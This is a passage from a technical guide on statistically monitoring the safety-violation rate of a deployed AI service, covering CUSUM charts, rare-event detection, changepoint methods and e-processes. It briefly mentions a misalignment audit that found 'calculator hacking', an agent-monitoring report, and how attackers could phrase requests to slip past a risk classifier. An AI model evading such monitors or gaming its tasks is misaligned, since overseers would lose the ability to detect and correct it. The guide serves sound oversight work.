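The CUSUM's speed advantage over a single-day limit grows as the operator demands fewer false alarms. With 20 categories, the Bonferroni correction raised the single-day alert level to 40 violations, and the average time to detect a rise to 25 violations a day grew to 290 days. A CUSUM with the same ARL0 needs an h of about 36 and detects the rise in about 14 days. But when its sum is zero, that CUSUM needs 59 violations in one day to raise an alert that day. An operator who uses such a high h should also keep a single-day limit and count the false alarms from both.

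The CUSUM also detects a rise to 25 sooner than the weekly check against a fixed reference. The weekly check raises a false alarm about once in ten years and takes about two weeks to detect the rise, even if the rise begins on the first day of a week. A CUSUM with the same false alarm rate takes about 11 days.

Combining the charts seems to gain little. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* examined a design that feeds an EWMA into a CUSUM. For any version of this design, the researchers could find a plain CUSUM with nearly the same delay when the change is present from the start of monitoring, and a shorter delay in the worst case.

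All these figures assume Poisson counts. If the true rate also varies by 10% from day to day, the CUSUM's ARL0 falls from about 370 days to roughly 190. Woodall cites advice to use the negative binomial distribution in such cases, and the operator can replace the Poisson with it in the simulation.

### Supplementary run rules

Another way to catch small rises is to keep the three-sigma limit and add rules about patterns. The best-known rules, from Western Electric, also raise an alert when two of three consecutive points lie more than two standard deviations from the mean on the same side, when four of five lie more than one standard deviation from it on the same side, or when eight in a row fall on one side of the mean.

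Each added rule causes more false alarms. According to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010), the Western Electric rules cut the ARL0 of a two-sided chart from 370 checks to under 100. *Shewhart ARL*, a guide from the software vendor SigmaXL, reports a simulation of a chart with eight such tests. The average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation fell from 43.9 points to 9.7, but ARL0 fell to 88.5. By Siegmund's approximation, a two-sided CUSUM detects the same shift in about 10 points with an ARL0 of 370, so it is about as fast with a quarter of the false alarms.

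A single run rule can also be slow to detect an increase. In the running example, eight days in a row with more than 20 violations would occur by chance about once in 1,250 days. After the mean rises to 25 a day, the average wait for such a run is 22 days, because any day with 20 or fewer violations restarts the count.

Run rules still make sense for someone reading a chart by eye, because these rules don't require a running total. An automated system can calculate a CUSUM as easily as it can apply run rules.

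### The size of the reference sample

*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) gives 100 to 125 observations as a standard guideline for setting up a control chart. For a daily rate, that is three or four months of data. A CUSUM needs at least that much data because it adds up any error in the reference every day.

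The next table shows how the CUSUM's ARL0 changes in the running example when the estimated mean is off by one standard error, which is common. The operator scales r to the estimate and leaves h at 18.4.

| Days in the reference | Standard error of the mean | ARL0 if the estimate is too low | ARL0 if the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.85 | 110 days | 1,400 days |
| 125 | 0.40 | 200 days | 680 days |

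The three-sigma limit is less sensitive. With a 28-day reference, the same errors would give it an ARL0 of about 210 or 670 days.

An operator who can't wait four months could grade more turns from the days already stored. Grading 450,000 turns a day for 28 days finds about as many violations as grading 100,000 a day for 125 days. This reduces only the sampling error, so it helps less if the true rate varies from day to day.

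Self-starting charts avoid the wait by updating the mean and standard deviation as data arrive. They suit a new product, but a rise in the first few weeks becomes part of the reference. Some machine-learning software has a similar weakness. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that the Page–Hinkley test, a popular method for detecting changes in data, is mathematically a CUSUM. But its users most often set the reference to the average of all the data so far, including the current value.

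Suppose a test sums how far each day's count exceeds a reference value, which is the running average plus a margin of 2.5. If the system has 20 violations a day for 28 days and then 25 a day for another 28, the running average rises to 22.5 and the reference value to 25, so the sum stops growing. An operator who uses a library version of the test should check whether it accepts a fixed mean.

### Adjusting for the risk of each case

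A fixed reference assumes that the cases stay equally difficult. Steiner and colleagues removed this assumption for heart surgery, where a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them. They used 2,218 operations from 1992 and 1993 to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 30 days, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Their CUSUM then tests whether the odds of death have risen by a factor R. For a patient with predicted risk p, the scores are

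death: ln[ R / (1 − p + Rp) ]

survival: ln[ 1 / (1 − p + Rp) ]

With R = 2, the death of a patient in the lowest risk group adds 0.67 to the sum, while the death of a high-risk patient might add only 0.26.

Without the adjustment, the chart signaled that trainee surgeons were doing unusually well and that one experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had been given easier cases and the experienced surgeon harder ones.

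With h = 4.5, the chart's ARL0 was about 9,600 patients, or nine years of operations. After the odds of death doubled, it took an average of 215 patients to raise an alert. A CUSUM that summed observed minus expected deaths took 485 with the same ARL0. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, also found in simulations that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performed much better than the variable life adjusted display, which is popular in hospitals.

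For rare violations, the formula becomes very simple. Let E_t be the number of violations expected today, given the mix of requests. The chart is then the ordinary CUSUM with a reference value that changes daily:

r_t = (R − 1)·E_t / ln R

In the earlier weekly-cycle example, E_t was 20 on weekdays and 30 on weekends. A chart designed to detect a 25% rise uses an r_t of 22.4 on weekdays and 33.6 on weekends. A Saturday with 31 violations lowers the sum, while a Tuesday with 31 raises it by 8.6. As with any adjustment for the mix of requests, the chart won't show growth in the risky uses themselves.

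### Checking a model's forecasts

Franck and colleagues extended the risk-adjusted CUSUM to monitor prediction models. A model is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Their chart compares the hypothesis that the forecasts are right with an alternative in which the true odds are

A × (forecast odds)^B

With B = 1, this is Steiner and colleagues' test for a change in the odds. Other values of B describe forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious. The researchers set the limit by simulation at each step, so the chance of a false alarm stays constant even when the forecasts or the number of cases vary.

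The researchers tested the chart on a neural network trained to tell vehicles from animals, using training images that included no planes or birds. After recalibration, the network's forecasts for 8,000 images of familiar kinds triggered no alert. When the researchers then gave it only planes and birds, the chart raised an alert after 47 images. In practice, new kinds of images would probably arrive mixed with familiar ones, so detection would take longer. The choice of alternative also mattered, since two of the four versions they tried never detected the change.

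An operator could use this chart with a grader that gives each reply a probability of being a violation, using the human labels from the audit sample to check whether those probabilities are still calibrated. Franck and colleagues advise finding out why calibration failed before correcting it, because the cause may be a new model version or a new kind of input.

### Control charts on neural networks

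*Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) describes work going back to 2004 that used ideas from control charts to track the error rates of classifiers. Those methods need correct labels, which are often unavailable after deployment. The paper instead charts embeddings, the lists of numbers inside a network that summarize each input. Its chart raises an alert when new embeddings lie too far from those of the training data. This can detect unfamiliar inputs, but they aren't necessarily safety violations.

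Later work is closer to monitoring a violation rate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) sets out Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts for AI in health care. In *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (Kang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a neural network uses a photograph to estimate how likely a product is to be defective, and an EWMA chart tracks the estimates. This is much like charting a grader's output. In tests on a standard set of industrial images, the chart usually raised an alert as soon as the defects began. Mislabeled training images made the estimates less accurate, and the method became less effective once mislabeling passed a certain rate.

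The results for language models are less encouraging. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested charts on long dialogues, where a model's answers can get worse as the conversation grows. The researchers developed their rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM detected the decline in only 6 of 18 dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold on a different measure detected it in 11 and 16, but also raised alerts in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues where nothing had changed. An operator should therefore re-estimate the reference and h for each model.

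The researchers also found that in ordinary dialogues the decline began with the first turn, so there was no healthy period for estimating a reference. A violation rate can have the same problem if a product has been unsafe since launch. In that case, only the absolute ceiling would reveal that the product is unsafe.

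## Very rare and severe violations

For the most serious safety rules, such as a ban on helping to build weapons, an operator may find only a few violations a year. Charts of the violation rate then take months to show a doubling, and weeks without a violation are weak evidence that the system is safe.

If the true rate is one violation per million turns and the operator still grades 100,000 turns a day, the operator should expect one violation every ten days. People have to check every flagged reply, because a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 2,000 will produce about 500 false flags for each real violation. The calculations below count only confirmed violations and assume that the grader misses none.

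### Where the three-sigma rule breaks down

With a known mean of 0.1 violations a day, the three-sigma limit is 0.1 + 3√0.1, or about 1.05. One violation is just below the limit, so an alert requires two on the same day. At this rate, that happens by chance about once every 214 days. If the rate doubles, it happens about once every 57 days, so the operator waits about two months on average for an alert that could easily be false.

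At this rate, a rolling seven-day baseline flags an isolated violation but not a second one three days later, which is the more worrying pattern. If the last seven days had no violations, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so a single violation triggers an alert. If they had one, the limit rises to 1.28, and a single new violation is too few to exceed it. With a 28-day window and k = 3.36, a single violation triggers an alert only if the window contains two or fewer violations, which is true about 47% of the time.

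Most days look the same whether or not the rate has doubled, because about 90% of days have no violations at the original rate and 82% have none at the doubled rate. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes the same problem in small hospitals. For one complication with a normal risk of 1.25%, 92% of seven-patient samples contained no cases, and 84% still contained none when the odds doubled.

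Counting violations over a longer period improves detection only slowly. A single test with a 1% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the violation rate needs about 140 days of data, even if the operator knows the original rate exactly. The model may not stay in use that long. In the data that Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5.1's traffic covers four weeks, and GPT-5.2's begins two days later.

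### What zero violations show

If an operator grades n turns and finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which drug safety specialists use for side effects that did not appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. It comes from asking which rate p would give no violations only 5% of the time:

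(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the upper limit is p ≈ 3/n. A week without violations covers 700,000 turns and gives an upper limit of 4.3 per million, over four times the rate in the example. The limit falls to one per million after 30 days without violations.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events don't prove a treatment harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. For an AI operator, thoroughness depends on the grader's sensitivity, r, and the limit becomes 3/(rn). A grader that catches one violation in five would need 150 clean days to support the same claim.

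### The smallest rate a sample can reveal

Williams and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem when they searched ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misalignment. They couldn't write a grader for a behavior nobody had described, so they relied on an automated audit to find it. Before looking at the results, they worked out how common a new behavior would have to be for the audit to find it reliably:

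1. They assumed that the audit would find any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample.
2. They allowed for up to ten new behaviors and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. Dividing the 5% equally gives each behavior a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.
3. They solved for the rate θ at which P(Binomial(N, θ) < 10) = 0.005, where N is the number of sampled turns. The expected count has to be about 20.
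4. With N at about 700,000, θ is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000 turns.

The first step is the weakest because the only evidence for it is one relatively common behavior, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before GPT-5.1's release. If a behavior could be recognized from a single example, an expected count of 5.3 would be enough, and the detectable rate would fall to about 0.8 per 100,000.

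The next table applies both calculations to the running example.

| Graded turns | Upper limit if there are no violations | Rate that almost always gives ten violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (one day) | 30 per million | 200 per million |
| 700,000 (one week) | 4.3 per million | 29 per million |
| 3 million (30 days) | 1 per million | 6.7 per million |
| 36.5 million (one year) | 0.08 per million | 0.5 per million |

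OpenAI's floor for measuring a behavior, one in 200,000 messages, corresponds to about 3.5 cases in 700,000 turns. That is usually enough to show that the behavior exists, but the standard deviation is over half the expected count, so a comparison between two models would mean little. OpenAI adds that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million; the chance is about 10%.

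### Charts of the gap between violations

An operator can chart the gaps between violations instead of the daily count. A g chart plots the number of units (here, graded turns) between events, and a t chart plots the time between them. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a chapter of an online book, uses a g chart for 2,193 births, 16 of which involved a dangerous lack of oxygen. More than half of the two-week periods had no cases, so a chart of counts was mostly zeros. The g chart has a point for every case and signals an improvement after 518 births without a case.

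These charts are much better at showing improvement than deterioration. If the mean gap is g, its standard deviation is √(g(g + 1)), which is almost g when gaps are long. The lower limit, three standard deviations below the mean, is therefore negative, and no gap can be short enough to cross it. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) compared four charts with similar false alarm rates in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* and found that the g chart could not detect increases in the event rate at all. An operator could still use one to check whether a fix has worked. In the example, the upper limit is about four million turns, or 40 days, without a violation.

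Setting the lower limit from the exact probability distribution makes alerts possible but slow. To get one false alarm per 100 violations, or every 1,000 days, the chart must alert only when two violations occur within 2.4 hours of each other. After the violation rate doubles, such a pair takes about 250 days to appear on average.

The wait is so long because a single short gap contains little information. A gap of x days is

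2e^(−0.1x)

times as likely after a doubling as before it. This ratio can never exceed 2, even if the second violation comes a minute after the first. Short gaps are more informative about large jumps, since the ratio can reach 10 when the rate rises tenfold.

Adding together the gaps between violations helps. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes a chart that plots the total time taken by a fixed number of events. With groups of four violations and the same false alarm rate, the operator would alert when a group takes less than 12.7 days. This would detect a doubling of the violation rate in about 80 days if the doubling began at the start of a group.

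### The Bernoulli CUSUM

The Bernoulli CUSUM updates a running sum after every graded turn, so it doesn't need daily totals or fixed groups. It uses the same scores as the earlier surgical CUSUM, but every turn has the same risk p₀, the normal violation rate. If p₀ is one in a million and the chart is set to detect a doubling, each violation adds 0.693 to the sum, and each safe turn subtracts 0.000001, or 0.1 a day, until the sum is back at zero. A single violation therefore stops affecting the sum after a week. With a limit of 3.5, the default in *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a sum that starts at zero triggers an alert after six violations within six days or eight within 20. This chart gives a false alarm about every 3.3 years and takes 72 days on average to detect a doubling.

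*CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* (Bourke, 2021) gives settings that minimize the delay in detecting rate increases of different sizes. The table converts these results to days for the running example, with one false alarm per 100 violations, and compares them with results for a chart that checks each gap between violations separately.

| Rise in the rate | Violations before the CUSUM alerts | CUSUM delay | Single-gap delay |
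|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 21.1 | 141 days | 446 days |
| 2 times | 12.6 | 63 days | 251 days |
| 3 times | 7.9 | 26 days | 112 days |
| 5 times | 5.4 | 11 days | 41 days |
| 10 times | 4.0 | 4 days | 10 days |

A CUSUM can also update only when a violation occurs, using the number of turns since the last one. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* shows that this version gives the same alerts as a CUSUM that updates every turn, if the two start from matching values. Some researchers had concluded that it was faster, but the apparent advantage came largely from comparing a chart with a head start to one that started at zero.

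Updating after every turn matters most when the alternative is a weekly or monthly total, because it detects a problem less than a day sooner than a daily total would. Neuburger and colleagues applied control charts to deaths after bowel cancer surgery at a hospital with about 30 operations a month. The CUSUM signaled in month 9, while a monthly p chart with run rules took until month 13.

Two assumptions are hard to meet for AI systems. The first is that violations occur independently. When Bourke tested gaps between violations that were moderately more uneven than chance would produce, the chart designed to detect a doubling of the violation rate gave a false alarm every 44 violations instead of every 100. With still more uneven gaps, it gave one every 20. Counting repeated violations by one user as a single event should reduce this problem.

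The second assumption is that the operator knows p₀. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 100 violations, or nearly three years of data in the example. Neuburger and colleagues suggest that hospitals can use an external target rate instead. An AI operator could likewise use its absolute ceiling as p₀.

### Grading more of the risky traffic

Grading more turns shortens all these delays. The operator can also get much of the benefit by oversampling risky traffic, as Pinterest does. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach, called stratified sampling, as future work for rare failures.

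Suppose a service handles 10 million turns a day with 10 violations among them, and a cheap classifier marks 1% of turns as risky, including eight of the 10 violations. The operator can still afford to grade only 100,000 turns. The risky turns and the ordinary turns form two strata, and the operator grades a share s of the turns in each, where s can differ between the two. To estimate the daily total, the operator weights each violation found by 1/s, the same inverse weighting as in Pinterest's estimates. A stratum with λ expected violations then adds λ/s to the variance of the estimate.

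| Share of grading spent on risky turns | Violations found per day | Standard deviation of the estimated total (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform sample) | 0.1 | 32 |
| 17% | 1.4 | 17 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 20 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 45 |

The best split for estimating the total is about 17%. It halves the standard deviation, but even the halved value is larger than the total. At 90%, the operator finds 72 times as many violations as with a uniform sample but gets a worse estimate, because one violation found among the ordinary turns would count as 990 violations in the total.

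The unweighted count from the risky stratum is better for an alert. If half of the grading is done there, the operator finds four violations a day. By Bourke's figures, a CUSUM chart of that count with a false alarm every 500 days then detects a doubling in 3.3 days, compared with 50 days for a uniform sample. This works only if the new violations also fall in the risky stratum and the classifier stays the same. Some grading of ordinary turns is still necessary because the chart would miss violations by an attacker who learns to phrase requests so that the classifier does not flag them.

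### When to review every violation

Even a good chart needs several violations before it can raise an alert. In the table of CUSUM delays, when the violation rate doubles, the alert comes after about 12.6 confirmed violations. If the operator grades 1% of traffic, users will have received roughly 1,260 violations by then. An operator who finds that unacceptable should have someone review each violation as soon as the grader flags it, rather than wait for the rate to cross a threshold.

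Individual review makes sense when a single violation could cause serious and irreversible harm, or when violations are rare enough that people can read them all. Usable instructions for a biological weapon meet the first condition, and so does an agent breaking into a real company's network. A violation that occurs once every ten days meets the second, whatever its severity, if the team can also review the false flags. The example has about 50 false flags a day, and a second, stricter grader could sort the flagged cases so that reviewers read the most likely violations first.

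In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) from its internal coding agents. The monitoring produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, few enough for people to read, and none at the highest level. With no alerts at that level, there is no rate to chart, and the first case would need investigation regardless of any statistical test. By the rule of three, 10 million trajectories without such a case would put the upper limit on the rate at 0.3 per million, if the monitor would have caught every case.

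A reviewer can also learn things that a count doesn't show, for example by running the same prompt 100 times to see whether the violation was a fluke or something a user can reproduce at will. A CUSUM of confirmed violations is still worth keeping, because a reviewer who handles one case every week or two may not notice that cases are becoming more frequent.

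## Changepoint detection and sequential tests

The operator of a CUSUM must choose the size of rise to detect, and the chart gives only a rough date for when the rise began. Changepoint methods estimate both the size and the date from the data. Some search a complete record for past changes, which helps with dating an incident or checking a reference period. Others raise alerts as data arrive. Sequential tests, a related family, limit false alarms however often the operator checks the data.

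### Finding changes in past data

Methods for past data divide the record into segments, each with a constant violation rate, and search for the division that fits best. Extra segments always improve the fit, so each changepoint adds a penalty, β. The best division has the lowest total cost:

total cost = sum of segment costs + β × number of changepoints

A common segment cost is twice the negative log-likelihood. For Poisson counts, the cost of a segment of n days with S violations is −2S ln(S/n), omitting terms that are the same for every division. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) gives two standard values for the penalty β. Akaike's criterion sets β at 2p and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets it at p ln N, where p is the number of parameters each changepoint adds and N is the number of days in the record.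 A changepoint in a violation rate adds a date and a new rate, so p is 2. For 56 days, the BIC penalty is 8.05.

Suppose an operator wants to use 56 past days as a reference, but the rate averaged 20 violations a day in the first half and 25 in the second. Placing a changepoint in the middle lowers the segment costs by 15.6, nearly twice the penalty, so the method reports it. A shift from 20 to 23 would lower them by only 5.9, which is less than the penalty, so the method could easily miss it.

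Binary segmentation, the oldest common search method, finds the best single changepoint, splits the record there, and repeats the search in each part. It is fast but can miss a short incident. For example, a 56-day record might have 20 violations per day, except for three days near the middle with 40. The best single split lowers the cost by only 2.9, less than the penalty for adding a changepoint, so binary segmentation stops and misses the incident. Two changepoints, one on each side of the incident, would lower the cost by 43, more than their combined penalty of 16.

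An exact search avoids this mistake. Let F(s) be the lowest cost for the first s days, and C(t, s) the cost of a single segment from day t + 1 to day s. If the last changepoint came after day t, the best division of the earlier days is already known, so

F(s) = min over t < s of [F(t) + C(t, s) + β], with F(0) = −β

The PELT algorithm ("pruned exact linear time") speeds this up by discarding dates that can no longer be the best last changepoint. It discards date t once F(t) + C(t, s) is at least F(s). For any later day, putting the last changepoint at s then gives a total at least as low as putting it at t, because splitting a segment never worsens its fit. In simulations by Killick and colleagues, PELT was far faster than the unpruned search. Binary segmentation was faster still but substantially less accurate.

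According to *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014), PELT's running time grows in proportion to the amount of data only if the number of changepoints does too. This hardly matters for daily rates, since a year of data has only about 67,000 possible segments. *focus and focus-cpt* lists the software packages changepoint for R and ruptures for Python. These detect abrupt changes and would fit slow drift as a series of steps, so a package that fits changes in slope, such as cpop, is better for drift.

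The choice of penalty β matters more than the algorithm's speed. If daily counts have twice the Poisson variance, a false changepoint lowers the cost function about twice as much, so the operator should double β. Removing weekly cycles first also makes sense. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a range of penalties. A changepoint that appears under all of them is more credible than one that disappears when β rises slightly.

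The operator can date an incident by estimating the changepoint, then compare that date with the log of model, prompt and grader updates. If violations double from 20 to 40 a day, the estimated date is usually exact, but if they rise only to 25, it can easily be several days off. The operator may then be unable to tell which of two updates in the same week was responsible.

Running PELT every night and alerting on any new changepoint is a poor substitute for a control chart. PELT's penalty suits a single analysis of a complete record, and it doesn't set the ARL0 of a nightly check, which is the average number of checks before a false alarm when the violation rate hasn't changed.

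### The generalized likelihood ratio

For live data, the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) considers every possible start date for a rise and, for each one, the new rate that fits best. If S is the number of violations since a possible start date and E is the number expected at the reference rate, the evidence for a rise is

S ln(S/E) − (S − E), when S is greater than E

The GLR is the largest of these values over all start dates. In the ten-day CUSUM example, there were 180 violations from day 4 onward, compared with 140 expected. This gives 180 × 0.251 − 40, or 5.2, the largest value for any start date. The GLR therefore gives the same start date and estimated new rate (25.7) as the CUSUM. E depends on the number of turns graded, so days with incomplete samples need no special treatment.

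The GLR's advantage over a CUSUM is largest when the rise differs from the size the operator planned for. Two days with 45 violations each give 10.1 units of evidence in a CUSUM designed for a rise to 25, but 23.0 in the GLR. But the GLR needs a higher threshold, because trying many rates makes a high value more likely to occur by chance. For an ARL0 of about 370 days, the threshold is near 5 by a rough calculation, compared with 4.1 for the CUSUM in the same units.

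The operator should check the threshold by simulation. *focus and focus-cpt* demonstrates this with 500 simulated sequences of 100,000 values each, all with no change. It takes the maximum statistic from each sequence and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of these maxima, which is 31.2 on the scale of its software, where the statistic is twice the GLR. This limits the chance of a false alarm within 100,000 values to about 1%, which is a different target from an ARL0. The threshold is imprecise because only five of the 500 maxima lie above it.

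Checking every start date becomes slow if the statistic updates after each graded turn, because each day adds 100,000 possible start dates. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Ward, Romano and Eckley, 2023) shows that for Poisson and many similar models, only about ln n of n start dates can ever maximize the statistic. On a plot of cumulative violations against time, only the corners of the tightest convex outline around the points can be the best start date, so the software can discard the rest without changing the answer.

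### Bayesian online changepoint detection

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method for computing the probability that the rate has changed recently. The method tracks the run length, r_t, the number of days since the last changepoint. Each day the run either grows by one or ends, and the probability that it ends is the hazard rate, H. If changes come every 100 days on average, H is 1/100.

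Let π be the probability of today's count, given a run length and the counts during that run. The algorithm updates the joint probability of each run length and the data:

growth: P(r_t = r_{t−1} + 1, data) = P(r_{t−1}, earlier data) × π × (1 − H)

change: P(r_t = 0, data) = sum over r_{t−1} of P(r_{t−1}, earlier data) × π × H

Dividing by the total turns these into probabilities that add up to 1.

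For counts, π is easy to calculate if the rate has a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers, with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/b. After n days with S violations, the parameters become a + S and b + n, and the probability of x violations the next day is

π = Γ(a + x)/(Γ(a) x!) × (b/(b + 1))^a × (1/(b + 1))^x

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions.

In the running example, a = 4 and b = 0.2 for a new run, so a new rate has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The current run has lasted 28 days with 560 violations, so its parameters are 564 and 28.2. To keep the example short, we consider only one alternative, a new run starting today. Today's count is 40.

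| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of 40 violations | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new rate began today | 1% | 0.65% | 0.000065 | 63% |
| The old rate continues | 99% | 0.0038% | 0.000037 | 37% |

A second day with 40 violations would lower the probability of the old rate to about 0.1%. If today's count had been 25, the probability of a new rate would have fallen from 1% to 0.6%, because 25 is ordinary under the old rate.

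The hazard rate matters most on the first day. After the count of 40, the probability that the rate had changed would be 86% with H = 1/30 and 15% with H = 1/1,000. Adams and MacKay used 1/250 for daily stock returns and 1/1,000 for weekly counts of coal-mining disasters. An AI operator can estimate H from how often past updates changed the rate and use a higher value on release days.

The operator should base alerts on the total probability of short runs, such as those under 14 days. The probability that r_t is zero does not work as an alert signal. With a constant hazard, it equals H every day, whatever the data, because the change formula multiplies every term by H. The alert rule must also require that the new rate is higher, since the method detects improvements too.

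Two weeks after a lasting rise, the run is no longer short, so the alert stops, much as it does with a rolling baseline. To prevent this, the operator can calculate the probability that the current rate exceeds the approved reference rate. Alerting when that probability reaches 95% doesn't guarantee a particular false alarm rate, because the probability depends on the hazard, the gamma distribution and the Poisson assumption. The operator still has to find the ARL0 by simulation.

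### Why repeated significance tests fail

One familiar method is to test every day whether the average rate since launch is above the registered rate, which is the rate written down before monitoring began. Each test has a 5% false positive rate, so the chance of at least one false positive grows with every test. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives this chance for a trial that compares two equally good treatments and tests all the accumulated data at regular intervals. It is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000, and it approaches 100% if the tests never stop.

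The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly when tests are repeated on accumulating data than when each test uses a separate sample, because each test reuses most of the earlier data. With separate samples, ten tests at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which concerns online experiments, found in simulations that repeated testing is a serious problem at realistic sample sizes too.

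Classical sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, solve this by fixing a stopping rule in advance. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) contrasts them with "anytime-valid" methods, whose error guarantee holds for any stopping rule. These methods suit an operator whose team may look at a chart because of a user complaint or news report.

### E-processes

The main anytime-valid tool is the e-process, which works like a gambler's bankroll over a series of fair bets. It starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the violation rate hasn't risen, the e-process has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time, even one that depends on the data.

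A likelihood ratio is the simplest example. Suppose the registered rate p₀ is 20 per 100,000, or 20 violations a day in the running example. To bet on a rise to λ₁, the operator multiplies the current value each day by

e^(−(λ₁ − 20)) × (λ₁/20)^x

where x is the day's count. If the true rate is 20, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, and if it is lower, the expected multiplier is below 1.

The operator doesn't know the new rate in advance, but a mixture likelihood ratio can cover several possible rates. For example, it can put a third of the starting value on each of 25, 30 and 40, multiply each part by its own factor every day, and add up the results. The total is still an e-process because it is an average of e-processes. It is always at least a third of the likelihood ratio for any one of these rates, so the mixture needs only about two more days of data if the true rate is 25.

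If the alert comes when the e-process reaches 1/α, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The proof is short:

1. Stop at the first alert, or on day n if there has been no alert by then.
2. The expected value at that point is at most 1.
3. The value is at least 1/α whenever there has been an alert, so its expected value is at least (1/α) × P(alert by day n).
4. Therefore P(alert by day n) ≤ α. This holds for every n, so it holds for the whole life of the monitor.

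This is Ville's inequality. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* uses the same bound for medical evidence that researchers reanalyze whenever a new trial appears.

After the ten days of the CUSUM example, which had 242 violations in total, the mixture is about 18, just below the threshold of 20 for α = 5%.

A long quiet period makes an e-process very slow to detect a later change. At the normal rate, the component for a rate of 25 typically shrinks by about 40% a day. If the rate rose to 25 after 100 quiet days, that component would take about three more months just to get back to 1. An e-process therefore works best when the operator knows when a change might start, such as the day of a model release, and can start the process then.

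### E-detectors

For changes at unknown dates, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new e-process every day and add them up. The sum, M_t, is an e-detector. For a single bet with daily multiplier L_t, the operator doesn't have to store the separate processes, because

M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1), with M_0 = 0

The 1 is the new day's stake. For a mixture, the operator keeps one such sum for each possible new rate and averages the sums. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the average is still an e-detector, and that the mixture needs enough components to cover a wide range of possible changes.

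By day T, the operator has staked T units on fair bets, so the expected value of M_T is at most the expected value of T. This holds even if T is the day of the first alert. If the alert comes when M reaches 1/α, then

ARL0 = E[T] ≥ E[M_T] ≥ 1/α

With a threshold of 370, ARL0 is at least 370 days. No simulation is necessary, but the true ARL0 may be higher than intended, which slows detection. In the ten-day example, the mixture e-detector reaches 70 on day 9 and 248 on day 10. One more day with 25 violations would take it to about 430, so it would raise an alert a day after the CUSUM.

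The e-process bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while the e-detector bounds only how often false alarms occur. An ARL0 of 370 days typically means about a 60% chance of a false alarm within a year. Shin and colleagues note that an e-detector can provide the stricter guarantee if the daily stakes shrink so that they never add up to more than 1. But the longer the monitor has been running, the longer detection then takes. With a 5% lifetime limit and a stake of 1/(j(j + 1)) on day j, a rise to 25 after one year would take roughly 26 days to detect, compared with about 10 for equal stakes and a threshold of 370.

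A team that can investigate an occasional false alarm should probably choose the ARL0 guarantee. The stricter guarantee makes more sense if an alert automatically withdraws a model.

Shin and colleagues tested an e-detector on eight seasons of scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that the margin in any game was at most 80 points and that the team's average margin had been −1 or worse. With an ARL0 of at least 1,000 games, the detector signaled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

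### Combining grader labels with human labels

E-processes applied to grader labels test the measured rate, which includes the grader's mistakes. Prediction-powered risk monitoring tests the true rate by combining many grader labels with a few human ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate each period's rate as

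η × (grader's rate on unreviewed outputs) + (human rate − η × grader's rate on reviewed outputs)

Suppose η = 1 and the grader flags 3% of the unreviewed outputs. On the reviewed outputs, it flags 3.5% and people flag 2.5%. The estimate is 3 + (2.5 − 3.5), or 2%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't require separate estimates of r and f. A bad grader makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided the reviewed outputs are a random sample. The operator can change the weight η while learning how good the grader is, but each day's value may depend only on earlier data.

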